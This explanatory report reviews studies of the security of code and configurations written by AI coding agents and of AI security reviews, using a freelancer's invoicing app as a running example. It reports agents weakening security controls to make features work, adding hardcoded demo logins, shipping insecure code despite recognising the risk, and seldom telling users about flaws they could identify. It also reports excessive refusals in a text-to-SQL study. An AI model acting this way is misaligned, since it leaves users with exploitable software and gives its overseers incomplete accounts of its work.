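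The model barely used extended thinking. On a simple request, its median reasoning was 29 tokens (word fragments), compared with 886 for its median answer. Longer reasoning might help more, but nobody has shown that here. Extended thinking also required a higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random, so the modes differed in more than reasoning. None of the differences between the three modes remained statistically significant when Shaw compared all 12 configurations with each other and corrected for the number of tests.

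Even if the effect is real, it is small compared with the gap. A 13% reduction would lower the AI rate from 3.5 times the human rate to about 3 times.

### Requests for insecure settings

The benchmark's main weakness is its choice of requests. Of the 100, 52 asked for an insecure setup, such as a server with a public address and an open port for remote login, so a model drew warnings for doing what it was asked. Another 33 asked for a protective setting, such as a private storage folder. Only 15 described what the system should do and left security to the model.

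The results therefore combine insecure settings that the requests asked for with ones the models produced without being asked. Someone like the freelancer, who would not think to mention security at all, needs to know about the unrequested ones. The insecure requests made up 43 of the 60 simple tasks and produced 73.2% of the warnings on those tasks, so they affect the results most for small files, where the gap looks largest.

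Shaw's first preprint described the requests as purely functional. Chauhan, who studies AI repairs of cloud configurations in *IaC-Guard-V* (2026), found the error by auditing the released files, and Shaw corrected the paper. Chauhan also independently classified 49 of the requests as insecure, 41 as protective and 10 as purely functional. The two classifications agree on 75 of the 100 requests.

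| Requests included | Shaw's sorting | Chauhan's sorting |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.50 times the human rate | 3.50 times |
| All except the insecure ones, by configuration | 2.40 to 3.87 times | 2.48 to 4.21 times |
| Purely functional ones only | 4.01 times | 2.50 times |

The second row supports Shaw's main result, because every configuration stays above the human rate even without the insecure requests. The last row is the most relevant to unprompted behaviour, but its result depends on whether Shaw or Chauhan sorted the requests. That row covers 149 files in Shaw's sorting and 103 in Chauhan's, spread over the 12 configurations. Shaw accepts that the benchmark cannot isolate what models do by default and calls for a larger set of purely functional requests.

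The human-written files are not a proper control group either, because the people who wrote them had different tasks and many of the files are examples rather than configurations for live systems. A fair comparison would give engineers and models the same requests, which would say only what the system should do, without mentioning security.

A scanner warning also doesn't prove that a flaw can be exploited. Two of the three scanners rated severity, and they rated half of their warnings on the AI files as low or informational and 18% as high or critical. The totals combine the warnings from all three scanners, so a single open port can be counted more than once. Most of the files would not have gone live as written, since only 27% to 35% of those from the leading models passed a basic validity check.

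### Two scanners, two verdicts

In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) varied how much security guidance they gave models, rather than comparing models with people. They gave seven models 17 AWS tasks involving storage, encryption keys and networks, with three levels of security detail. The lowest level did not mention security. The middle level included general advice, such as to encrypt data and block public access. The highest level listed the scanners' own checks by number, along with the settings that satisfy them.

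Each model answered every version of a task five times, and Vargas and colleagues scanned only the valid files. A file passed Trivy if it had no warnings of medium severity or higher, and it passed Checkov if it failed no checks. The table gives the number of files that passed, along with the number of files scanned at the highest level.

| Model | Scanner | No mention of security | General advice | Checks listed |
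|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Trivy | 4 | 102 | 124 of 134 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Checkov | 0 | 4 | 31 of 134 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Trivy | 5 | 78 | 84 of 106 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Checkov | 0 | 0 | 2 of 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | Trivy | 2 | 51 | 24 of 146 |
| GPT-5.4 | Checkov | 0 | 0 | 2 of 146 |

A few lines of general advice produced most of Claude Opus 4's improvement on Trivy. The four small open models in the study almost never passed either scanner, whatever the request included. GPT-5.4 did worse with the full list than with general advice. Vargas and colleagues think the list led it to build more elaborate systems, with dependencies between parts that Trivy could not resolve.

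Of the same 134 files from Claude Opus 4, 92.5% passed one scanner and 23.1% passed the other. Neither figure is the share of files that are secure. The two most common Checkov failures were missing event notifications, which report changes to stored files, and missing copies of the data in a second region. One such omission was enough to fail a file. Notifications and second copies may be worth having, but lacking a second copy of the invoice PDFs doesn't let a stranger read them.

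The Trivy result may overstate how secure the model's configurations are, for the opposite reason. The request included the checks that the scanner would run, so a high score shows that the model can follow a checklist, but is weaker evidence that it would avoid dangers not on the list. Neither scanner could check whether the right program had access to the right folder, since that depends on what the app is for.

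Vargas and colleagues also let the models revise their files using the scanners' warnings, which fixed some of the failures. They did not scan any human-written files, which might fail these strict tests almost as often, so the near-zero pass rates at the lowest level do not show that people would have done better.

### When nobody mentions security

Konala, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to the freelancer's in *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code*. Ansible is a tool that installs and configures software on existing machines. The researchers asked 16 models from 2024 and 2025 to set up Tomcat, a web server, and did not mention security. They then compared the results with 119 human-written Tomcat setups from a public library.

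All 16 AI versions contained insecure patterns, including passwords written directly into the files. Six set no file permissions, so access depended on the machine's defaults. On a security score from 0 to 1, the AI versions averaged about 0.60 and the human ones about 0.64. This gap is much smaller than Shaw's, but the two measures differ and this one is based on a single file per model.

Konala and colleagues next added a published list of security controls to the request. Twelve of the 16 models failed to produce valid code that followed it. Claude Opus 4 did best, meeting 95% of the controls for Tomcat and all of those for the MongoDB database. The best human-written versions met 24% and 43%. But the people who wrote them could not be given the list, because their work was already finished, so this comparison does not show that the model is better at writing secure configurations.

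The evidence on identity policies like the two JSON examples is older. In *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025) took 47 AWS policies, mostly from user forums, and had a software engineer describe each in ordinary language. Given these descriptions, GPT-4 usually wrote policies that allowed different requests from the originals, and the researchers found them too broad. When the engineer instead used a fixed format to specify who could do what to which folder, most of GPT-4's policies were precise.

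GPT-4 is long out of date, but a better model would have the same difficulty with a vague request. "Let the download page read invoices" does not name a folder, so the model has to choose how much access to give, and a wildcard (`*`), which covers every folder, works wherever the invoices are stored.

### Changes to real projects

Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, collected 349,156 pull requests that changed cloud or server configurations between January 2025 and May 2026. They separated agents openly listed as the author from "silent" agents, whose work a developer submitted but which left traces in the commits. A language model labelled about 231,000 of the changes, and the researchers corrected the totals using a human-checked sample.

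Pull requests from silent agents widened someone's permissions 14.2% of the time, compared with 9.5% for openly credited agents and 9.8% for humans. The difference between silent agents and humans was too uncertain to establish. Even if it is real, it may be because silent agents' pull requests were larger, with a median of 302 changed lines compared with 71 for humans.

Wider permissions can be legitimate, because new features often need new access. When agents added resources to existing infrastructure, 24.1% of their pull requests widened permissions, but Barrak and colleagues did not judge whether the access was excessive. Within the same project, maintainers merged permission-widening changes from silent agents about as often as those from people.

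The closest comparison in the study paired 2,645 agent pull requests with human ones from the same project and period. Agents introduced a "sustainability" problem, such as an oversized server or logs kept for too long, in 10.4% of cases, and humans did in 10.3%. Because the comparison counted only sustainability problems, it is not evidence about security.

Shaw's results and these can both be right. The models Shaw tested each answered a request once, with no existing project to follow and no chance to revise. Agents in real projects work among settings people have already chosen, and a developer can correct the result before submitting it. The paired method would suit a security comparison because it holds the project constant, but it would need to check for excessive access instead of waste.

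## Why do models leave out permission checks?

The simplest explanation for why the agent left the page for invoice 17 open is that nobody told it customers may see only their own invoices. Researchers have also suggested that agents copy insecure code already in the project, reproduce code and habits from their training, and lose track of security rules, or drop them to get features working, as a project grows. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions. Stating the rule should fix the problem if the rule was just missing, but if agents copy the project's code, their own code should be more secure in projects where the existing code is secure.

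The missing rule and copying are the best-supported explanations so far, though most of the evidence on copying concerns memory errors rather than permissions.

### Rules that are not in the code

If missing rules are the cause, agents should do well where the code shows what to check, and badly where the right check depends on what the software is for. Wu and colleagues sorted the 150 vulnerabilities in their benchmark into eight families and pooled the results of all six agents.

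| Weakness family | Vulnerabilities | Working code | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 77.5% | 34.3% | 44.2% |
| Path and file handling | 24 | 89.4% | 24.3% | 27.2% |
| Injection | 40 | 86.4% | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| Deserialization | 7 | 96.8% | 19.0% | 19.7% |
| Access control | 24 | 91.7% | 18.3% | 19.9% |
| Input validation and limits | 16 | 85.4% | 14.6% | 17.1% |
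| Server-side request forgery | 7 | 89.7% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| Information exposure | 8 | 88.2% | 0.7% | 0.8% |

Deserialization turns stored or uploaded data back into program objects, as in the YAML import task. Server-side request forgery makes a server fetch an address or file that the user should not be able to reach through it.

An agent can usually prevent memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list, in the lines it is writing. One task, from the image library libheif, involved following a list of references from one image to another. The list could be empty, but the specification didn't cover that case. Five of the six agents handled an empty list safely. Qwen3.8-Max's log contains no mention of the danger. The model wrote the check because programmers normally include one when they loop over a list that may be empty.

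In a second task, from syft, a tool that lists the components of software, six agents had to write a nine-line block of settings that included the password for a signing key. All six gave the password the same labels as the settings around it, so syft printed it in its detailed logs and in reports that users often publish. The official fix changes two labels. In a third task, from LocalAI, an application for running AI models, the specification described how the server should open a file but not which files it was allowed to open. None of the agents restricted the server to the folder where the models are stored.

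Seven of the vulnerabilities were of the same type as the invoice 17 flaw (CWE-639). Six agents attempted each one at three task sizes, for a total of 126 attempts. The code worked in 98.4% of these attempts, but it both worked and was secure in only 19.8%.

These results mostly fit the missing-rule explanation, with two exceptions. Access control scored about the same as deserialization, where the defence can be as local as choosing a parser's safe mode. Code injection, in which a program runs a user's input as code, scored 4.9%, far below access control, although the danger is visible in the code. Some of the differences may also come from the programming language, since nearly all the memory-safety tasks were in C or C++ and most of the access-control tasks were in languages used for web applications. The lowest figures rest on few cases. The 0.7% score, for example, is one success in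 144 attempts at eight vulnerabilities.

The syft case is also ambiguous. The project contained a clue that the field needed different treatment, since it was called "password". But GLM-5.3 had looked at neighbouring settings to match their style, so the error is as much a case of copying as of a missing rule.

Lack of effort is a poor explanation for the missing checks. For most of the models, secure solutions took about as many steps as working but insecure ones, and Claude Fable 5, which had the highest combined rate, used the fewest steps. A general reminder to write secure code raised most agents' scores, but information exposure and server-side request forgery remained among the lowest-scoring categories. This is consistent with the agents lacking a specific rule rather than a general concern for security.

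### When the request states the rule

*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test by giving the model the permission rule. In text-to-SQL, a model turns a question in ordinary language into a database query. Each request named the user's role and listed the data that role could use, and the model had to write a permitted query or refuse.

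The main tests used rules about tables, columns and operations. A small additional test used rules about rows, which are closer to the invoice case because they can limit a role to the records of one department or region. GPT-5 broke the rules on 2.15% of requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 2.82%, GPT-4o-mini on 26%, and the coding version of DeepSeek V3.2 on 50%. Stating the rule therefore seems to be enough for strong models, at least on simple databases, but not for weak ones.

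The row-level test covered only five databases and 134 questions, which the researchers combined with different roles to make 298 cases. Each of the five rounds paired every question with one role, so GPT-5's 2.15% rate is about three questions per round. The published scores imply that the models should have answered only about a third of the requests, and that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each refused more than a quarter of those. Their low rates therefore partly reflect excessive caution.

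Even with explicit rules, strong models committed violations more often on harder databases. With column rules, GPT-5's violation rate rose from 2.6% on the easiest set of databases to 10.5% on the next and 17.8% on the hardest. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 4.9% to 7.7% and then 13.3%. The harder sets also contained more forbidden requests, but not enough to explain the whole increase. Not every violation was a leak, because Fei and colleagues also counted cases where the model should have refused but wrote a query using only permitted data.

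This supports the missing-rule explanation less than the low percentages suggest. The models were always given the rule, so the test cannot show how much stating it helped. Obeying a rule while writing one query is also easier than building an application that enforces the rule against every visitor, which is what the freelancer would need the agent to do.

### Copying the code nearby

In both experiments by Sun and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, only the security of the surrounding code changed, so they test copying directly.

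In the web experiment, agents built 24 small applications, such as a task board and a quiz site, in each of four programming languages, making 96 tasks. The agent worked in its own folder. The rest of the project was empty or contained up to five finished applications in neighbouring folders, in secure or insecure versions. The new application did not depend on its neighbours, and the request did not mention them. The researchers then ran functional tests and real attacks on the new application.

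With insecure neighbours, the share of attempts that produced working, secure applications fell by 2.1 to 4.5 percentage points across the three models, an average of 3.4. With secure neighbours, it rose by an average of 4.4 points. Each model made only 288 attempts per condition, so chance could easily produce a drop of this size in any one of them. But all three did worse with insecure neighbours and better with secure ones, and when the models were told to follow the existing style, the effects grew as the researchers increased the number of neighbours from one to five.

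The pattern of flaws also suggests that the models were copying, rather than writing worse code in general. Insecure neighbours had little consistent effect when the new application could not have the same types of flaw. When the researchers made the neighbours insecure in one way at a time, the largest increases were in poorly protected passwords, access to files outside the intended folder, and cross-site scripting, in which a site runs a stranger's code in a visitor's browser. Faulty authorization was possible in 14 of the 24 applications but was not among the largest increases, so the web experiment is only weak evidence that copying causes missing permission checks.

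The second experiment used the 20 gaps in C and C++ projects, each at the site of an old memory error. Similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check in one version and lacked it in the other. In one task from OpenSC, a smart card software project, GPT-5.6-Sol read a similar function in another file, then included the check when that function had one and omitted it otherwise.

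Across five models, the share of secure solutions averaged 35.4 percentage points lower in the insecure version, a much larger gap than the 7.8 points between secure and insecure neighbours in the web experiment. Sun and colleagues suggest that agents copy more when they have to read the surrounding code to do the job. The choice of tasks probably contributed too, because the researchers started with 1,507 known flaws and looked for ones with similar code elsewhere in the project and enough information there to write a secure version. The result therefore shows how strongly agents can copy when similar code is available, but it doesn't measure how often they do so in ordinary work.

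These rates cannot be compared with the benchmark's, which come from harder cases and stricter tests. The ETH researchers also made sure that each project contained the information needed for a secure solution, while many of the benchmark's tasks depend on a rule that isn't stated anywhere. The useful figure from the ETH study is the difference in rates between two versions of the same task.

### Telling agents how to treat existing code

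Sun and colleagues also added short instructions to the requests. In the C and C++ projects, the instructions changed the gap between the secure and insecure versions but never closed it.

| Added instruction | Gap across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the project's structure and code style | 39 to 55 points |
| Avoid bringing in bugs from existing code, or follow security best practices | 11 to 32 points |

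When given general advice to follow security best practices, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote secure solutions 100% of the time in projects where the existing code was secure, but only 68% of the time where it was insecure. Nearby insecure code therefore made the model's solutions less secure even with the advice.

In the web experiment, asking GLM 5.3 to follow the existing style doubled its loss from insecure neighbours, from 4.5 to 9.0 points. A warning not to copy bugs returned Claude Opus 5 to its score without neighbours and partly helped GLM 5.3, but did not improve GPT-5.6-Sol's score compared with no instruction. The warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbours compared with the request to follow the existing style. With the warning, the agents seem to have relied less on all the existing code, not only the insecure parts.

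For the freelancer, a harmless-sounding request to make a new page match the old ones could therefore be risky if the old pages lack ownership checks.

### Finding the flaw when asked

Models can often find these flaws in their own code when asked, which suggests that ignorance of the dangers is not the full explanation. Sun and colleagues took the vulnerable C and C++ solutions that three agents had written in the insecure projects and, in the same session, asked each agent whether its code contained any bugs. On average, the agents identified the exact flaw in 69.9% of cases. GPT-6 Astra did best, at 75.8%, and Claude Opus 5.5 did worst, at 64.2%.

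The models rarely mentioned the vulnerability without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in its closing message in 11.8% of vulnerable cases and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%. GPT-5.6-Sol, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra never did.

When asked separately why they had written the code that way, the agents pointed to similar vulnerable code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. A model's account of its own reasons may be wrong, but the experiment supports this one, because changing the nearby code changed the result.

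The 69.9% should be read with some caution because asking about bugs implies that there are some. All the code the agents reviewed was faulty, so the figure also does not show how often they would report a flaw in sound code. Memory errors are visible in the code, but a missing ownership check is harder to recognise if the project does not specify that invoices are private. Still, the result is evidence against ignorance as the main cause of the flaws in this experiment, since the agents could usually name the danger but had not applied that knowledge while writing the code.

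### Code and habits from training

A model might leave out permission checks because it memorized a well-known project's published code during training and reproduces its flaws, or because it learned a general habit of allowing access. Security experts working with Wu and colleagues read 120 failed runs, 20 from each model, to find out why the agents failed. They found a different pattern for each model.

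| Model | Main pattern in its failed runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Reproduced published code word for word more than any other model, flaws included |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Often rebuilt the published version from memory, and sometimes loosened a strict check |
| GLM-5.3 | Allowed access by default when the specification was ambiguous or the component complex |
| Kimi-K3 | Did only what the specification spelled out, and dismissed security problems that its own tests revealed |
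| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Left out basic defences or wrote validation that did not validate anything |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Mostly wrote code that ran badly, for example by freezing or becoming extremely slow |

GLM-5.3's pattern is the most relevant to permissions because some of its code declared a security check and then never called it. When a specification doesn't define who may use a feature, allowing access is less likely to fail a functional test than denying it. Wu and colleagues suggest that training agents to pass tests may have encouraged this, but they did not test the idea. Experiments that reward security during training would provide better evidence.

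The review covered only failures and describes patterns without giving counts. It cannot show whether agents also relied on memory when they succeeded, perhaps by recalling a version of the code with the flaw already fixed.

The benchmark's results provide a rough test of whether remembered code is the main problem. If it were, agents should do better on the 35 Java vulnerabilities, which came from companies' own code that the models are much less likely to have seen than public projects. Claude Fable 5 did do better, with 34% of its Java solutions both working and secure, compared with about 22% of its other solutions. GPT-5.6-Sol did worse, with 16% compared with about 27%. For all six models together, the figures were 18% for Java and 22% for the rest. The comparison is uneven because the Java tasks included more than half of the deserialization and request-forgery cases, but it gives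 little reason to think that memory explains most of the failures.

The ETH study supports the same conclusion. Its agents plainly recognised some of the public projects. GPT-5.6-Sol tried to retrieve the original source code in half of its C and C++ runs but failed because the agents had no internet access, and GLM 5.3 mentioned remembering the original in its reasoning in 64% of runs. The agents could draw on the same memories in both versions of each project, yet they wrote less secure code in the insecure version. Memory may contribute to some flaws, but it did not stop the existing insecure code from influencing what the agents wrote.

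### Eight failure modes in real applications

In a real project, an agent can follow a rule at first and later drop it. Deng and colleagues looked for such failures in the 1,186 vulnerabilities from their audit of live applications. Two of the researchers independently read the faulty code, its commit history and any comments, then described how each flaw had arisen. Their initial labels agreed well (a kappa of 0.82), and they settled on eight failure modes in three groups.

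| Group | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Vulnerabilities | Critical or High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Incomplete change propagation | A protection covers some parts of the application but not others that need it | 110 (9.3%) | 66% |
| Memory | Forgotten obligations | A temporary shortcut marked for later repair goes live | 50 (4.2%) | 90% |
| Objective | Demo-oriented design | The design includes an insecure stand-in so that the application can be shown quickly | 174 (14.7%) | 79% |
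| Objective | Function-fix side effects | The agent clears an error by weakening a security control | 100 (8.4%) | 77% |
| Knowledge | Insecure instructions | The project's written instructions ask for something unsafe | 9 (0.8%) | 100% |
| Knowledge | Hallucination | Security code relies on something that does not exist | 13 (1.1%) | not stated |
| Knowledge | Hidden security rules | The code breaks a necessary rule that nobody stated | 658 (55.5%) | 58% |
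| Knowledge | User-dependent security | Security depends on a step that the agent leaves to the user | 72 (6.1%) | 67% |

"Memory" here means keeping track of a rule within a project, not remembering code from training. In one application, an agent added a key check to a new group of addresses but left 11 older ones open. In another, the login page had a note to add password verification later, but the page went live without it and let people in without a password.

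The objective group covers cases in which an agent put a working feature ahead of a secure one. One agent stored login tokens in the browser in a form that anyone could decode and added a comment saying this was for a demo. Another could not get the normal login to work, so it added a second login with a fixed username and password.

The cases in the knowledge group are more varied. One project's instructions told the agent to protect a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, and the agent did. Another application called an encryption function that does not exist, and its error handling let it keep running without effective encryption. A third exported backups of its user database on the assumption that the owner would keep them out of the public code repository, but the owner uploaded them.

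The 658 cases of hidden security rules support the missing-rule explanation, but that count may be too high because this is the easiest label to apply. If the history shows no forgotten note, weakened control or unsafe instruction, the remaining explanation is a rule that nobody wrote down. The researchers could count an insecure instruction only if it survived in the project's files or comments, so some of the 658 may have begun with an unsafe request in a chat that nobody saved. Deng and colleagues also link broken access control to several failure modes, including incomplete changes and forgotten obligations, so a missing permission check is not enough to identify which failure produced it.

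Their replay experiment is a better test of causes. They chose 70 of the vulnerabilities, covering every mode except hallucination, and restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared. They then asked an agent to build the same feature, three times under each of eight setups. The flaw came back in 434 of 1,680 runs (25.8%).

With the standard set-up, flaws that had arisen from fixing an error returned in 48% of runs, those from demo-oriented designs in 31%, those from hidden rules in 24%, and those from incomplete changes in 13%. The order is uncertain because these rates come from as few as nine vulnerabilities per mode. But pressure to make something work may be at least as likely as a hidden rule to produce a flaw each time it arises. Hidden rules could still account for more flaws overall because almost every feature has some.

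Using a stronger model helped only up to a point. Hidden-rule flaws returned in 41% of runs with GPT-5.6-Luna, the weakest of the three models tested, and in 24% with both the mid-range GPT-5.6-Terra and the stronger GPT-5.6-Sol. This is a guess based on 66 runs per model, but a more capable model may work out more of the unstated rules, until the remaining ones depend on facts that only the owner has.

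The logs also show that in 90 of the 434 runs in which the flaw returned (20.7%), the agent acknowledged the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix. It would be wrong to attribute these failures to a lack of knowledge, however the original vulnerability was labeled.

### Permissions set by the platform

None of these studies tested whether agents set file permissions correctly on different operating systems, so applying the explanations to platform permissions is an inference. The benchmark's 24 weakness types do not include incorrect default permissions, and the ETH tasks covered web flaws and memory errors.

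The missing-rule explanation should apply especially strongly to platform-specific permissions. An agent building the invoice page can at least infer from a `customer_id` column that invoices belong to people. When it creates the payment key file with mode 0600, nothing in the project indicates that Windows will ignore the restriction and take the permissions from the folder. Claude Code's own flaw on Windows (CVE-2026-35603) depended on who may create folders in ProgramData, and Android's old rule for a missing `android:exported` value was also part of the platform, not the app. A model may have learned all of this in training, but it has to consider the platform without any reminder in the code.

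If the agent works on Linux, its tests cannot reveal that a key file is unprotected on Windows. The agent can create the file, inspect its mode and try to open it from a second account, and Linux will correctly refuse access. Windows instead decides access by the file's access control list, which these tests don't check.

Existing project code and training data could both make this error more likely. A project that already calls `os.chmod` in ten places gives the model ten examples to copy, none of which restricts who can read a file on Windows. Public code probably contains many more examples of Unix permissions than of Windows ones, so a model trained on it may default to the Unix method. Kim and colleagues found that the professional developers they tested, most of whom mainly used Linux, had the same difficulty.

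Researchers could separate these causes by having agents save the payment key on Windows and changing one thing at a time: whether the request says that only one account may read the file, whether the project already has a function that sets a correct access control list, and whether the agent can run its tests on a Windows machine with a second account. If agents set the right permissions once the request stated the rule, that would support the missing-rule explanation. If they still used the mode bits when given the rule, and corrected the fault only after the second account had opened the file, habit and the lack of a test that could catch the fault would be more likely causes.

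## What mistakes do models make when they review code?

When coding agents were asked to check their own vulnerable C and C++ code, they named the exact flaw in 69.9% of cases. Because all of that code was faulty, the result does not show whether they can recognise code with no flaws. A reviewer also has to explain each flaw well enough for someone to fix it.

Suppose the freelancer asks a model to review the invoicing app. The review could go wrong in four ways:

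- The model misses a real flaw. It passes the invoice page, which shows invoice 17 to any logged-in customer.
- The model raises a false alarm. It reports that strangers can read the public price list, as they are meant to.
- The model flags the right line for the wrong reason. It blames the invoice lookup for SQL injection, so the freelancer rewrites the query and the page still shows anyone's invoice.
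- The model proposes a repair that does not work. It correctly reports the missing ownership check, then adds a check that the visitor has logged in, which the page already had.

### Precision and recall

Two measures describe the first two errors. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real flaws that the reviewer reports:

precision = real flaws reported / all reports

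recall = real flaws reported / all real flaws in the code

Suppose the invoicing app has 10 flaws. One model files 20 reports, and eight of them describe different real flaws. Its precision is 8/20, or 40%, and its recall is 8/10, or 80%. A second model files only three reports, each describing a different real flaw, so its precision is 100% but its recall is 30%. The second model gives developers no false reports to check, but it misses seven flaws, while the first misses two.

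Researchers can measure a model's precision by checking whether each flaw it reports is real. Measuring recall requires knowing every flaw in the code, which nobody does for a real application, so researchers use code with known flaws, often pairing the vulnerable version with the repaired one. A model that flags both versions has probably not recognised the flaw.

### False alarms

The audit of 200 live applications by Deng and colleagues shows how much checking AI reviews need. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and GitHub Copilot, running GPT-5.3-Codex, each audited every application twice.

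| Stage | Reports left | What the stage removed |
|---|---|---|
| Four audits of each application | 11,150 | – |
| Merging and tracing | 2,125 | Duplicates, and flaws that AI had not introduced |
| Automated check | 1,287 | 838 candidates that failed the check |
| Two human reviewers | 1,186 | 101 more that the reviewers did not accept |

The largest drop, from 11,150 to 2,125, is almost no evidence of false alarms, because four audits that describe the same flaw in different words produce four reports of one real flaw. The false alarms are among the 939 candidates (44% of the 2,125) that failed the later checks, which gives a precision of 56%. The true precision could be somewhat higher, because a flaw can be real even if the checkers find no way to exploit it.

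An automated agent did most of the sorting of real bugs from false alarms. It traced whether a visitor's input could reach the suspect code, looked for protections along the way and tried a harmless probe on the live site. Of the suspected bugs that then reached human reviewers, 92% were real.

These figures don't measure how many flaws the audits missed. Each stage only removes reports, so a flaw that all four audits missed is never counted. Deng and colleagues had to measure missed flaws separately, for example on the practice application Juice Shop, where the high recall came from combining four audits. A freelancer who runs a single review would probably find fewer flaws.

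Models sometimes report vulnerabilities in trivial code. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* describes a test of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on code that developers had obtained from ChatGPT. One file contained only one harmless line, which wrote a message to an error log, but the models still suggested several types of vulnerability. Asking a model to look for security problems may itself encourage such answers.

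### Missed flaws in longer code

*Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari, 2026) tested how well ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Gemini 2.0 Flash find security problems in scripts for Ansible and for Puppet, a similar tool. In 169 simplified, insecure snippets from the programming forum Stack Overflow, ChatGPT found 80% of the problems and Gemini found 71%. In 341 complete, insecure scripts from GitHub projects, ChatGPT found only 42% and Gemini 51%.

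Length explains at most part of the drop. In 75 of the GitHub scripts, the problem was a comment such as "TODO", which might point an attacker to unfinished work but is not itself a vulnerability. The models ignored most of these comments, and the Stack Overflow set had none. Without these cases, detection on the GitHub scripts rises to about 52% for ChatGPT and about 62% for Gemini. Both models still did worse on full scripts, but by a smaller margin. Step-by-step instructions that also told the models to read the comments raised detection to about 90% for ChatGPT and two thirds for Gemini.

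The same models seldom wrote secure scripts themselves. Firouzi and colleagues gave them 89 requests based on insecure patterns in real scripts, such as encrypting passwords with SHA1, an outdated method. Each model produced a secure script for 7% of the requests. When the researchers added the word "secure" to each request, the share of secure scripts rose to 17% for ChatGPT and 8% for Gemini. Warnings became more common, but 44% of ChatGPT's scripts and 34% of Gemini's were still insecure and had no warning.

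Those requests steered the models towards an insecure setting, so the models often had to overrule the user to give a secure answer. Both models are also long out of date. The low rates therefore don't indicate how models handle everyday requests today, but they do show that a model can recognise an insecure pattern in a review and still write it on request.

A model can also write a scanner's rules instead of reviewing code, and one mistake in a rule then affects every later scan. Fakorede, Siddique and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks*, using Android Lint, the static scanner in Android's development tools. They gave four models plain descriptions of 113 existing checks. One check warns developers who start a secure random-number generator from a fixed value, which makes its output predictable.

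In the set-ups where models could revise their checks after seeing compiler errors and test results, 1,646 checks compiled, but 441 of them never passed their tests. Of those 441, 383 (87%) missed a problem they should have reported, and 212 reported nothing. A developer who runs a check that never reports anything sees the same result as for a clean project.

The 87% is a share of the failures, not of all 113 checks. In the best set-up, Gemini 3.5 Flash produced passing versions of 96 checks. The tests exposed missed problems better than false alarms, because they allowed extra reports on faulty examples and covered clean code unevenly. Only nine of the checks concerned security.

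### Missing permission checks

To find the invoice 17 flaw, a reviewer has to notice that a check is missing and confirm that no other part of the app already restricts customers to their own invoices.

Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, illustrate the problem with almost the same invoice page. They collected 30 published access-control flaws from 25 open-source web applications. The applications had a median of 220 routes (the addresses and actions an application responds to). The scanners CodeQL and Semgrep found none of the flaws.

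An agent running MiniMax-2.5, an open-weight model, found three when told to audit each application as a whole. It used an average of 59 of its 200 allowed steps, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it treated the audit as finished. Duarte and colleagues then had the same model list the routes and examine them one at a time. In the final version, the model also had to write down what each route should guarantee and describe a request that would break that guarantee.

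| Method | Known flaws found | Reports per application | Reports confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent searches freely | 3 of 30 | 6 | 73.6% |
| One route at a time | 18 of 30 | 119 | 40.5% |
| One route at a time, with written guarantees | 19 of 30 | 77 | 50.8% |

Most of the free-searching agent's misses therefore came from looking in the wrong places, not from failing to understand the flaw. But precision fell as recall rose, and somebody has to read 77 reports per application, about half of them wrong. The precision figures are based on the judgments of another model, Claude Opus 4.8. A security expert who checked a sample confirmed 42% of the final version's reports, compared with the model's 50%.

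The list of routes included the vulnerable route for 27 of the 30 flaws. The stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, reported 22 of those 27 flaws and MiniMax-2.5 reported 19, a difference small enough to be chance.

Agents do much better when someone tells them which part of the application to examine. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used 69 pairs of endpoints, in which one version had a published access-control flaw and the other had the fix. Claude Code flagged 91.9% of the vulnerable versions and OpenAI's Codex flagged 97.1%, both running the low-cost model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The same model without an agent, given only the endpoint and closely related code, flagged 46.7%. Claude Code also wrongly flagged 12.3% of the fixed versions, and Codex wrongly flagged 22.9%.

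These rates are not directly comparable with three out of 30, because the models and flaws differ. But Yang and colleagues named the endpoint, while the agent in the other study had to find it among hundreds of routes. "Check that customers can only open their own invoices on this page" is a much easier task than "check my app for security problems".

A check that looks right can also mislead a model. In one application that Yang and colleagues examined, the code checked whether a user could delete a particular access token, but it filled in the token's owner from that same user's account, so the check always passed. The equivalent in the invoicing app would be to handle Tom's request for Maya's invoice by checking whether Tom may open an invoice that belongs to Tom. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on its own reported no flaw and, when asked whether the code restricted deletion, cited this check. Both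 agents found the problem.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Most benchmarks count a review as correct if the model calls vulnerable code vulnerable. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also compared the models' explanations with diagnoses that experts had verified. Across ten models, 30.3% of the correct verdicts were based on wrong reasoning.

In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly judged a C function vulnerable, but it blamed a command that writes text into memory. The flaw was a nearby copying command, which the model had praised as "good practice". A developer who trusted the explanation would have repaired the wrong line.

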